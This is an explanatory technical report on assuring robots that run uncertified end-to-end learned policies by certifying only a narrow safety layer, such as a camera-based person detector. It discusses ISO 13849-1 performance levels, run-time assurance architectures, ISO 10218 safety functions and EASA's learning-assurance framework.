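# Assuring narrow learned safety functions in robots instead of whole end-to-end policies

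## What does it mean to assure one learned function and not the whole robot?

An end-to-end policy is a learned model that maps camera images, other sensor data and instructions directly to robot motion. Developers train it, largely on recorded demonstrations, rather than programming each movement. Machinery safety standards were developed for control systems whose designers could state in advance what every part should do, and nobody yet knows how to certify an end-to-end policy under them. One proposal is to leave the policy uncertified and protect people with a separate safety layer. Engineers then collect rigorous evidence only for that layer, including any small learned component inside it, typically a camera-based person detector.

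In a hypothetical factory cell, an end-to-end policy controls a robot arm that sorts parts from a bin. Ceiling cameras watch the floor around the arm, which stops when a worker comes close, whatever the policy was about to do. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes a lab version of the camera system at a Fraunhofer institute in Munich, where the arm performs set tasks instead of following an end-to-end policy. Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth images from different angles, so that a person hidden from one may still be visible to another. A learned detector is meant to trigger a safety stop when a person comes near. It must also distinguish people from the driverless carts that share the floor, because the arm is allowed to keep working when only a cart is nearby.

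*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists several existing end-to-end policies. RT-2 treats robot actions as a kind of language and produces them token by token. OpenVLA adapts a vision-language model into a seven-billion-parameter network that outputs actions. The π series keeps a pretrained vision-language model and attaches a separate network for continuous control. None of these designs has a separate component for keeping away from people that an assessor could take out and test.

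In machine safety, stopping the arm is a safety function, meaning a function whose failure can immediately increase risk. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a handbook from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives almost this case as its first example: stopping all dangerous movements of a robot when a person enters its working area. A specification for such a function has to include the event that triggers it, the reaction that brings the machine to a safe state (here, standstill), the time this may take and how often the function will have to act. Each occasion on which it has to act, such as a worker stepping into the monitored area, is called a demand. If the camera system's detector does not report the worker, that is a miss, and the arm keeps moving.

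### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1, the standard that machine builders mostly use for safety-related controls, grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a, the lowest, to e. The designer works out the level a function needs from whether the injury could be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often (more than once every fifteen minutes) or for long, and whether they could still get out of the way. In an example from Hauke and colleagues, a safety function on a paper-cutting guillotine needs PL e because the injury is permanent, the operator's hands are always near the blade and there is hardly any chance to pull them back. Kurzidem and colleagues settled on PL b for their person detector.

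Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The 2023 edition of the standard renamed this figure from a probability to an average frequency, a change that DGUV, the accident insurers' umbrella body, says has no technical effect. The ranges below come from Hauke and colleagues, and the right-hand column converts them into years of non-stop running.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
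|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses a parallel scale called the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4. SIL 2 covers the same band as PL d.

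The scale applies only to functions that face frequent or continuous demands, according to the current edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023). A function that has to act once a year or less falls under other rules, but a busy cell that people approach all day is well within scope. The level applies to the whole chain, from the cameras through the software to the contacts that cut power to the motors. Engineers add up the failure frequencies of the links, and the chain can never get a higher level than its weakest link.

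### Random and systematic failures

A failure rate per hour suits random hardware failures, such as a relay contact welding shut or a memory chip losing a bit, better than it suits some other kinds. Nobody can predict which relay will fail or when, but experience with thousands of relays gives a decent estimate of how often they fail, and a second channel running in parallel will usually keep working if the first fails.

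A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design or, for a learned component, the data, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Hauke and colleagues trace such failures to mistakes in specification or design, later modifications, and even faulty development tools. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the way people operate the machine removes the cause. Duplicating the hardware may not help, because two copies with the same mistake fail together. Since there is no good way to estimate the rate of systematic failures, ISO 13849-1 requires measures against them in addition to the limit on the probability of dangerous failure per hour, and judges those measures qualitatively. A control system that meets the hourly limit for PL d may therefore still not qualify for that level.

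This distinction matters a great deal for a learned detector, as the Fraunhofer test shows. Kurzidem and colleagues ran their detector on 2,520 images containing 7,532 marked people, and it missed 1,897 of them, about one in four. They had deliberately chosen hard images, with people partly hidden or fully covered up, so the rate is a poor guide to how the detector would perform in an ordinary shift. They then considered a system that looks at nine consecutive frames and fails only if it misses the person in all nine. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of that would be 0.2518 to the ninth power, roughly four in a million, which is below the PL b limit of one in 100,000.

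The authors say this holds only if the detector has no systematic errors, and they had already found some. It missed a person bending down to tie a shoe and a person carrying a box that hid most of their body from the camera. Someone tying a shoe stays bent over for far longer than nine frames, and a detector that misses them in the first frame will very probably miss them in the ninth. The multiplication therefore fails in the situations that cause misses.

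The two figures also have different units. Four in a million is a probability per sequence of frames, while the PL b limit is a frequency per hour, so comparing them requires knowing how often people come near the robot. With ten approaches an hour, and every missed approach counted as a dangerous failure, PL b would allow one miss in a million approaches. The nine-frame figure is then about four times too high, even assuming that misses in different frames are independent, which the example of the shoe-tying worker shows is false.

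### Where the evidence should go

Some engineers and researchers want to assure the whole policy of a robot like the one in the cell, because the danger comes from how the arm moves and the policy decides how it moves. Kim and colleagues, who reject this view, attribute it to researchers who train models to follow explicit principles, including the Gemini Robotics team, and to those who want safety to be a training objective from the start. The view is attractive because a policy that understood its surroundings could avoid hazards that a distance sensor cannot recognise, such as handing somebody a knife the wrong way.

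Kim and colleagues object that training creates no boundary between the model's decision and the motors. When a well-trained policy makes a mistake in a situation unlike anything in its data, nothing stops the movement. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a doctoral thesis, makes a similar argument from self-driving cars, where reliability in rare situations has come from mechanisms around the model and across its development, rather than from a particular type of model or more data alone.

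The more rigorous work on assuring policies from the inside has also ended up narrower than its aim. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) addresses a real weakness of external safety shields, which don't show which situations the policy already handles safely and which need an intervention. It uses formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every input in a given region. But the proof applies only to a compact module that works on safety sensor readings, and not to the large model that sees and reasons about the task. According to the paper, training may not make even this module safe in situations it rarely encounters, in which case verification shows where the policy needs changing. The result is still useful, and the navigation policy ran on a real mobile robot without retraining.

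Others, at the opposite end, want no learning in safety functions at all. Michael Bearman's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), written for workplace safety managers in EHS Today, argues that AI can make a warehouse more productive but that an independent fail-safe layer should provide the protection. Factories mostly work this way now, and there is a solid technical reason for it. It is easy to specify that a machine must stop when something breaks a light barrier's beam, but nobody can specify exactly what a person looks like. Kurzidem and colleagues, who are on the other side of this argument, acknowledge this difficulty. Machine learning is most useful where an exact specification is impossible, so testers have no exact specification to test against, and in practice the training data have to stand in for one.

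Without learning, robots need more space and work more slowly. Cages and light barriers keep them apart from people, and robots that share a floor with people often run much slower than they could. How much of that space and speed a learned detector would recover is a separate question, and the people selling flexible production have an incentive to give a high estimate.

The proposal to assure a narrow learned function and give the policy no safety credit lies between these two. "No credit" means that the safety argument must hold whatever the policy does, even if it sends the arm anywhere the arm can reach. The system is split into an unassured policy that moves the robot and an assured safety layer that can slow or stop it. This split works only if the policy cannot override the safety layer. The detector then needs learning assurance, aviation's term for planned evidence that a model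 was trained and tested on suitable data and works within stated limits. Its task is at least small enough to state. It must use images to report whether a person is in the area, and do so early enough for the arm to stop before contact.

Work on both policies and detectors supports this position. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot models that combine vision, language and action, concludes that industry cannot deploy them as unconstrained end-to-end controllers and must connect them to certified safety mechanisms. It cites the robot safety standards, chiefly ISO 10218, which set requirements for speed monitoring and safety-rated stops. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 states explicitly functional safety requirements that were previously implied, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Bearman could accept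 all of that. The disagreement starts with the detector, because Kurzidem and colleagues want the certified mechanism itself to contain a learned component, though they back it up with a conventional motion detector.

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the conflict between AI perception, which is probabilistic, and industrial standards, which call for deterministic behaviour. Its prototype, presented as a path toward PL d, runs perception, computation and control in two parallel channels on inexpensive processors. Two channels protect well against a processor failure, but if both run the same model on the same images, they will both miss the same people, such as the worker tying a shoe. Kurzidem and colleagues write that there is not yet a clear, straightforward way to a safe AI system.

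The narrow approach therefore depends on two claims, and either can fail without the other. The first is that the narrow function can be assured. Somebody must be able to show, to the standard a performance level requires, that the detector misses people rarely enough in the conditions where it will work, counting systematic misses. The detector must also remain usable. If it reported a person in every frame, it would never miss anyone, but the arm would never move. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of robot models for industry, notes that overly cautious stops already count against safety mechanisms in factories.

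The other claim is that assuring this function makes the robot safe enough. Even a perfect detector leaves this uncertain, because it responds only to whether a person is present. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot that sets a soft toy down on a hot stove. If nobody is in the monitored area, the safety layer would not stop it.

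## How can a robot run on a policy that nobody has certified?

The policy in the sorting cell never controls the motors directly. Ordinary control software turns its output into commands for the drives, which feed current to the motors. A separate safety controller can override those commands at the last stage, and it needs no information about the policy. It measures how the arm is moving and stops the arm if a measurement exceeds a limit or if a protective device, such as the person detector, sends a stop signal.

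### From the policy to the motors

Suppose the policy responds to a new camera image with a fast movement toward the aisle, at 1.5 metres per second. Its computer sends this target over a network to the robot's own controller. The *Safety FAQ* from robot-arm maker Universal Robots, last updated in May 2026, explains that the new edition of ISO 10218-1 requires outside software to have explicit permission to command the arm. Only one source can command it at a time, and a person with the teach pendant (the handheld control panel) can always take back control.

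The robot's controller then calculates how each joint has to turn and sends the drives a stream of targets. None of these steps protects people. If a worker is standing where the policy has aimed the gripper, the ordinary software will still carry out the movement.

The safety controller runs alongside the policy and has two channels that check each other. On Universal Robots' arms, it monitors the position and speed of each joint, the speed and force at the tool, the momentum of the whole arm and up to eight virtual walls. If the builder of the robot cell limits the tool's speed to 1 metre per second and the policy commands a faster movement, the arm starts the movement, passes the limit and stops. The safety controller reacts to the arm's motion without inspecting the policy's command, so the builder has to set limits that allow for a late reaction.

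The arm can stop in three ways. A category 0 stop cuts power to the drives at once, a category 1 stop brakes under control and then cuts power, and a category 2 stop brakes and holds the arm still with the power on. Breaking a limit triggers a category 0 or 1 stop. A signal from an outside protective device normally triggers a category 2 stop, which makes it easy to resume work. The person detector's output therefore goes to a safety input on the robot, and the policy has no part in the reaction. The builder can also wire the detector to a second input that switches the arm to stricter limits, so that the arm slows down when somebody is near and stops if it fails to slow down.

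Some suppliers put the safety controller in a separate box. Kendrion, for example, sells one certified to SIL 3 and PL e that connects to the robot's servo drives over an industrial network. Messages sent over the network also need protection. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the new edition requires countermeasures against data being corrupted or delayed in transit.

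Designers can add checks earlier in the path. In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando suggests treating a policy's output as "a proposal, not a command". Each proposal would state its speed, force and keep-out zones, expire after, say, half a second, and need approval from verification software before the arm moved. This could catch a bad movement before it starts. But local controllers would still have the final authority to stop the robot, and the extra software earns no safety credit unless somebody assures it too.

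### Simplex and run-time assurance

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this arrangement, called the simplex architecture, in the 1990s, long before robots ran on learned policies. They designed it so that a plant could use sophisticated control software without depending on it for safety. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes an uncertified advanced controller that normally runs the plant and a simple, pre-certified baseline controller that stands by. A decision module, also pre-certified, hands control to the baseline if the plant could leave its safe region before the next update.

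In the sorting cell, the policy is the advanced controller, the safety controller is the decision module and the baseline is a stop. Other machines need a more complicated baseline, which may be hard to verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes output unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented every collision.

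Aviation has turned the idea into a standard, ASTM F3269. The first edition, in 2017, covered only unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems in general and offers run-time assurance as an alternative when a function is too complex for the usual design-time assurance. Developers save effort only on that function, because ASTM still requires the monitor and the backup to meet the assurance level set by the aircraft's safety assessment. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the first edition to learned components, and accepts that a component may still behave unexpectedly as long as the architecture keeps that behavior from affecting safety.

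*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), opens with a case from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet went into a dive. An automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The "primary controller" was an unconscious human, and the system worked without detecting this. Hobbs and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when they change the primary controller. If that carried over to the sorting cell, its owner could install a new policy every week without changing the safety case.

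The simplex proof carries over to robots only in part, because its decision module works from a known state of the system. Joint sensors measure the state of a robot's arm very accurately, but the safety controller relies on a detector to locate people, and the detector sometimes misses them. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it. That position is more cautious than giving an end-to-end policy no credit and letting it run anyway.

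### Safety functions in every industrial robot

ISO 10218-1 covers the robot as the manufacturer ships it, before anyone has decided what will control it, so its list of safety functions is the same for a hand-written program and an end-to-end policy. Universal Robots counts 15 named functions in the 2025 edition, up from four in 2011. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) says the new edition requires more than 20. She is Universal Robots' compliance officer and led the group behind the collaborative-robot specification that the new edition absorbed. The two counts probably treat variants and conditional functions differently.

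The table lists some of the functions in *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011* (Nelson Shea, 2022), a preview of the draft standard. Details may have changed before the standard was published, and some functions apply only to robots with a particular capability.

| Safety function | What it does | Level in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | Stops the arm on a signal from a protective device | PL d |
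| Emergency stop | Stops the arm when someone presses the red button | PL c |
| Normal stop | Stops the arm in ordinary use, for instance at the end of a shift | PL a |
| Reduced and monitored speed | Keeps the arm below a set speed | PL d |
| Monitored standstill | Checks that a stopped arm with power on stays still | PL d |
| Enabling function | Allows manual movement only while the operator holds a switch in its middle position | PL d |
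| Start and restart interlocks | Prevent the arm from starting, or starting again, without a deliberate action | PL b |
| Single point of control | Lets only one source command the arm | PL a |
| Stopping time and distance limits (optional) | Ensure that the arm can always stop within a set time or distance | PL d |
| Speed and separation monitoring (optional) | Keeps the arm slow enough, or far enough from people, to stop before contact | PL d |
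| Power and force limiting (optional) | Keeps contact with a person below harmful force | PL d |

The 2011 edition required nearly all of these safety functions to reach PL d with two channels. The requirements are now lower for very weak robots, which form Class I. Hartmann and colleagues write that a Class I arm must weigh no more than 10 kilograms, push with no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres per second, and that its safety functions usually need only PL b. Nelson Shea explains that the arm must stay within those figures with every software limit switched off. Most industrial arms are in Class II.

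ISO 10218-1 does not require a robot to detect people, because speed and separation monitoring is optional. It requires a protective stop, and somebody else may supply the device that triggers it. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) allows the functions for working alongside people to be in the robot, in a protective device or in both. Part 2 of the standard covers the finished cell. It makes the protective stop mandatory and sets its default level at PL d, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the ISO robotics committee. A designer may use a lower level only after a more comprehensive risk assessment.

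The Fraunhofer detector aims for PL b, and a safety function can't be rated higher than its lowest-rated part. A PL d robot with a PL b detector therefore provides PL b protection at most. Anyone who wants to use such a detector as the only safeguard has to show that PL b is enough for the robot cell.

### What the partition depends on

The partition between policy and safety layer works only under certain conditions, the most basic being that the safety layer can always override the policy. Cutting power to the motors ensures this while the arm is stopping, because no command can move a motor without current. After a protective stop, the robot can either resume automatically or wait for somebody to press a reset button. If it resumes automatically, the policy may continue a movement it planned before the worker walked in, or swing the arm as soon as the detector stops detecting the worker.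 Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if the backup keeps control until a release condition is met. For a detector that misses people who bend down, the safer release condition is a person pressing reset from outside the area.

The arm must also be able to reach its safe state in time. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can save it. A safe state is one from which braking still works, which for a moving object means

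v² ≤ 2ad

where v is its speed, a the deceleration that its brakes can deliver and d the remaining distance. Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. Take an arm that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, with 0.3 seconds between a person's appearance and the start of braking. At 1 metre per second it needs 0.3 metres to react and 0.1 to brake, so 0.4 in all. At 2 metres per second it needs 0.6 and 0.4, so a full metre. (The person also moves in the meantime, which makes the real distances longer.)

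The policy affects this calculation because it chooses how fast the arm moves, how far it stretches and what the gripper picks up. An arm holding a heavy part at full stretch takes longer to stop than one with an empty gripper close to the base. Kim and colleagues point out that safety filters of this kind need a reasonably accurate model of how the robot moves. The builder can plan for the worst permitted case or use the optional stopping limits in the table. All this assumes that standing still is safe, which is true of an arm bolted to the floor but not of every robot.

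Another condition is that the policy and the safety layer should not fail from the same cause. In the sorting cell they might share cameras, a computer, a power supply or training data. Sharing a computer is dangerous because a policy that uses up the processing time can slow or crash the detector, so the safety controller has to stop the arm if the detector's output stops arriving. A complete loss of power is less of a worry, as long as the arm has brakes that close when the power goes out.

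Shared cameras and shared training data are harder to judge. Low sun through a window may hide a worker from both the policy and the detector. Unusual clothing may do the same if both were built from the same pretrained vision model. If engineers give the policy no credit for avoiding people, these joint failures don't change the calculated risk, because the engineers have already assumed that the arm will move toward the worker. But if they give the policy credit without admitting it, their estimate can be much too low. Suppose the policy avoids people by itself in 99 approaches out of 100, and the detector misses 1 person in 10,000. Multiplying the two failure rates gives one dangerous approach in a million. But if glare blinds both in 1 approach out of 20,000, the real figure is about 50 in a million.

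Machinery standards have tools for common-cause failures, which they apply mainly to duplicate channels inside a safety function. IEC 61508 uses a factor, β, for the share of failures that hit both channels. If one channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and β is 5%, adding a second channel of the same kind can't bring the pair below one dangerous failure in 2 million hours. ISO 13849-1 uses a checklist on which a design needs at least 65 points out of 100, with points for measures such as separate cables, different technologies, and protection against overvoltage and electromagnetic interference. No item covers shared training data. In the case of the worker tying a shoe, two detectors with the same model have a β close to 100%.

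The policy can also cause the detector to miss a worker even if the two share nothing. If the arm lifts a large box between a camera and a worker, the detector may miss the worker while the arm is moving. The three viewing angles in the Fraunhofer lab reduce this risk, but testers would have to include the arm and its loads in the detector's test images to measure by how much.

Finally, the policy must not be able to change the safety settings. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition requires ways to verify these settings, such as checksums that reveal a change. The edition also requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats. These measures protect better against a network intruder than against a careless design. If the input that selects the stricter limits comes from the policy's computer, the policy in effect sets its own speed limit. Payload settings raise a less obvious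 problem. Universal Robots lists the load's mass and centre of gravity among the safety parameters under the new edition. A policy that sorts mixed parts may have to report each part it picks up to the controller, which means an unassured model is setting a safety parameter. The builder can avoid this by entering the heaviest possible part once and accepting slower movement.

### How the policy changes the demand on the safety layer

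Even if a partition meets all these conditions, the policy still matters, because it influences how often the safety layer has to act and how fast the arm is moving when the layer acts.

Under IEC 61508, if a designer does not class a control system as safety-related but its failures create demands on the safety layer, the designer may not claim that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of non-stop running. A designer who needs to claim a lower rate, which would be in the range of SIL 1, has to develop the control system as a safety-related one. Even the permitted claim needs support from operating experience, reliability analysis or a recognised database, and the control system has to be independent of the safety layer.

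For an end-to-end policy, the need for data is a bigger difficulty than the 11 years. Developers retrain policies often, and experience with one version is little evidence about the next. An ordinary policy may also send the arm toward a person several times a day, because nobody has trained it to avoid doing so. It is usually more honest to claim nothing about the policy's safety and to work out how many demands the safety layer can handle.

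Suppose that the arm in the sorting cell moves at 1 metre per second, and that a marked walkway runs 0.7 metres beyond its reach. At that speed the safety layer sets a stopping zone 0.4 metres deep, so people on the walkway are outside it. Suppose also that ten times an hour somebody steps off the walkway into the zone, which should trigger a stop, and that the detector misses one such person in two million. This gives 5 dangerous misses in a million hours, or one in about 23 years of non-stop running, which is inside the range for PL b.

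The developer then installs a better policy, which sorts faster by moving the arm at 2 metres per second. No limit forbids this. The zone is now a metre deep and includes the walkway, so people walking past trigger a stop a hundred times an hour. The detector is as good as before, but it now makes 50 dangerous misses in a million hours, or one in a little over two years. The function has dropped from PL b to PL a, although nobody has changed the safety layer. To restore the old figure, the detector could miss only one person in 20 million. The arm is also moving twice as fast as before when a miss occurs.

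This is easy to overlook when failures are measured per hour, because a processor fails at random at the same rate whether ten people pass or a hundred. For most hardware, the number of demands barely affects the calculation.

Frequent stops also cause problems for some hardware. If the builder has wired the protective stop to cut power, each stop opens a contactor, a heavy-duty switch. Suppose a tenth of contactors of a given type have failed dangerously after 1.3 million operations. In a cell that runs 4,000 hours a year, they reach that point after 32 years at ten stops an hour, but after little more than three years at a hundred. Single-channel designs that rely on regular self-tests would also have to run those tests more often. ISO 13849-1 calls for about a hundred tests for every demand on the safety function, unless the system tests itself on each demand and still stops in time. Going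 from ten to a hundred stops an hour would therefore shorten the interval between tests from 3.6 seconds to 0.36.

A cell that stops a hundred times an hour also gets little work done. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that run-time safety methods mostly address collisions and similar local dangers, and seldom whether the vehicle can still finish its job. In a factory, stops that frequent would soon lead the people responsible for output to look for ways to make the safety layer less sensitive.

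Hobbs and colleagues are right that a new primary controller needs no new verification when the monitor is certain to catch every dangerous state. But if the monitor catches only most of them, each new policy needs at least a trial run to count how often it leads to a dangerous state before it replaces the old one.

### Where the policy falls in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies AI by use and by technology. At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system itself. The person detector is at level A1, where the AI can make decisions in the safety function automatically. Level B is for AI that engineers use only while developing such a system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, the AI is segregated and its behaviour controlled well enough that it has no effect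 on the safety function.

A model's technology class depends on how engineers can assure it. They can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give the necessary properties. For Class III, nobody can yet identify such methods. Large end-to-end policies are in Class III today, while developers of learned person detectors hope to show that their detectors belong in Class II. The report contains no requirements, which are left to its follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

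A designer has good reason to want the policy at level D. At level C, the policy's properties matter to the safety argument, and there is no accepted way to demonstrate those properties for a Class III model. The faster policy in the example clearly belongs at level C, because it increased dangerous misses tenfold.

Better design can bring the policy closer to level D. The builder could fix the stopping zone at one metre, sized for the highest speed that the safety controller permits, and count everybody who enters as a demand, whatever the arm is doing. The policy could then no longer enlarge the zone, but the arm would stop more often from the start. People would still enter more often if the policy kept dropping parts that they had to pick up. Level C is therefore the safer classification for an end-to-end policy next to a learned detector, and the safety argument should state the highest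 number of demands per hour for which it holds.

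## Why is a bounded function easier to assure than an end-to-end policy?

A learned detector belongs in Class II of ISO/IEC TR 5469 only if engineers can name methods that fill the gaps in the existing safety standards. Aviation's learning assurance is a long list of such methods. Robot builders don't have to follow them, but according to *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025), engineers in other fields already use the central process of learning assurance. Some of the methods work because the task is small and fixed, while others are hard to apply even to a person detector.

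Avionics engineers normally trace every line of code to a written requirement and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why neither check works on a neural network. Engineers can't trace an individual numerical weight to a requirement. Because every neuron takes part in processing every input, one test image can be enough to reach 100% coverage.

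The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposed moving the assurance effort to the data and the learning process, as Aviation Today (2021) reported. Its definition requires developers to show, through planned and systematic work, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The model must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle both new inputs (generalisation) and disturbed or adverse ones (robustness).

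### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw software development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA adds a second V for the data and training, making it a W. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sets out the steps. They would apply to the person detector in the sorting cell roughly as follows.

The developers begin with requirements for the detector and its operational design domain (ODD), the written list of conditions under which it is meant to work. Some conditions come from the cell, such as the light level, the distance between people and the camera, and how much of a person's body is visible. Others come from the sensor, such as contrast or blur from vibration. The permitted range of one condition may depend on another. For example, the detector might need brighter light for people farther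 away. The ODD can be narrower than the range of conditions in the cell, but then something else has to protect people in the remaining conditions, for instance by stopping the arm when a lamp fails.

Developers must judge how finely to divide these conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes a method for writing an ODD and applies it to an aircraft collision avoidance system. The resulting ODD was more detailed than those other teams had written for the same use. The level of detail matters because developers then judge the data against the ODD, and that check won't reveal missing data for a condition the ODD omits.

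The data must be complete, meaning they cover the whole ODD. One method EASA suggests is to divide the range of each condition into intervals, which turns the ODD into a grid of boxes, and count the images in each box. With ten conditions and five intervals each, the grid has 5¹⁰ boxes, or nearly 9.8 million, and most would stay empty. For the final check of the model's performance, EASA wants the data to cover only the combinations of intervals for each pair of conditions. Ten conditions form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 combinations, which a team can cover with effort. But a test set that covers every pair may still miss a combination of three conditions, such as a worker crouching behind a cart in low sun.

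The data must also be representative, with conditions appearing in the right proportions. Standard statistical tests can check this for simple quantities such as brightness or time of day. They are not enough for whole images because, as EASA concedes, nobody can codify every possible background.

Next, the developers divide the data into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions, and keep the test set for the end. In a safety-related application, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. This rule is weaker for video, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different data points but almost the same picture. It is safer to keep each recording, or even all recordings of the same person, in one set. If the developers change the data or the training after a poor test result, they may also need a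 new test set, because they have learned something from the old one.

The model stays fixed after training because EASA does not accept models that continue learning in service. Developers test it for stability under ordinary fluctuations, such as sensor noise, and for robustness in adverse conditions, such as fog. The robustness tests include inputs from outside the ODD and inputs designed to mislead the model.

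The second V begins when engineers convert the model to run on the cell's computer. They repeat the tests there because making the model smaller or faster during conversion can change its outputs. Many camera detectors run on graphics processors, and EASA acknowledges that aviation's hardware guidance doesn't yet address the peculiarities of these processors. Finally, the developers confirm that all the earlier checks are complete, review the ODD using what they have learned, and test the detector with its real cameras as part of the whole system.

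### How well the model will do on new data

EASA also asks for a quantified bound on how much worse the model could perform in service than in development. Let E_in be its error rate on the training data and E_out its error rate on new data from the same conditions. The developers need a figure ε such that

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. A classical result from learning theory gives

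ε = √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit.

With a million training images, a VC dimension d of 1,000 and δ at 5%, ε is about 0.09. A detector that missed 1% of people in training might then miss nearly 10% in service. That guarantee is already weak, and it gets weaker for larger networks because d generally grows with the number of weights. Vision networks have millions of weights. If d is a million, a million images give an ε of 0.83, which is useless. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take more than 120 billion images.

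EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large networks. Developers can instead derive a bound from the test results alone, which doesn't depend on the model's complexity but requires a large test set. Both kinds of bound assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the old, so neither is guaranteed to hold after a change such as a factory giving its workers new clothing.

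### What MLEAP could measure

EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find out whether developers could carry out these steps in practice. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis published the results through EASA (2024). They worked on three cases. One model transcribed air traffic controllers' speech, and another detected dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. The third case was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, for which a neural network has to reproduce large lookup tables.

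The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* shows that a dataset's completeness and representativeness are hard to measure, because measuring completeness requires knowing everything the dataset should contain. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect these properties, and none of the methods it tested could isolate even a few. All the methods gave "fuzzy" information that experts then had to interpret.

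The two properties also conflict, because developers have to include rare cases more often than they occur for a model to learn them. Suppose that 1 in 200 workers who enter the monitored area is bending down, and that a detector misses 40% of bending workers but only 0.1% of upright ones. A representative test set of 10,000 people would contain 50 bending workers, and the detector would miss 0.3% of people overall. If the testers add 1,000 more bending workers, they learn much more about the detector's weakness, but the overall miss rate rises to 3.9%. They can convert one figure into the other only if they know how often workers bend down, which few factories are likely to have measured.

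The MLEAP Consortium obtained precise generalisation bounds for networks of moderate size, but inconclusive ones for deep networks. Formal proofs of stability and robustness mostly hold only near one particular input. For example, a proof might show that no small change in brightness will make the detector lose the worker in a given photograph, but it would not apply to the next photograph. Proofs that cover all inputs are possible in some special cases where a model has few input variables.

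The consortium concluded that its methods cover classification systems reasonably well, and other types, such as transcription systems, much less well. The methods are therefore better suited to a detector that outputs only whether a person is present. But such a detector is narrow mainly in its output. Its input is a camera image with perhaps a million pixels, so most of the difficulties with completeness and proof remain.

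### Where the aviation rules stand

Much of this framework is still in draft. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers supervised learning, which uses training examples labelled with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples. EASA left reinforcement learning for later and planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

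On 3 June 2026 EASA followed with Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", including systems that operate with no human present. EASA is therefore starting to write guidance for learned systems that act as well as perceive.

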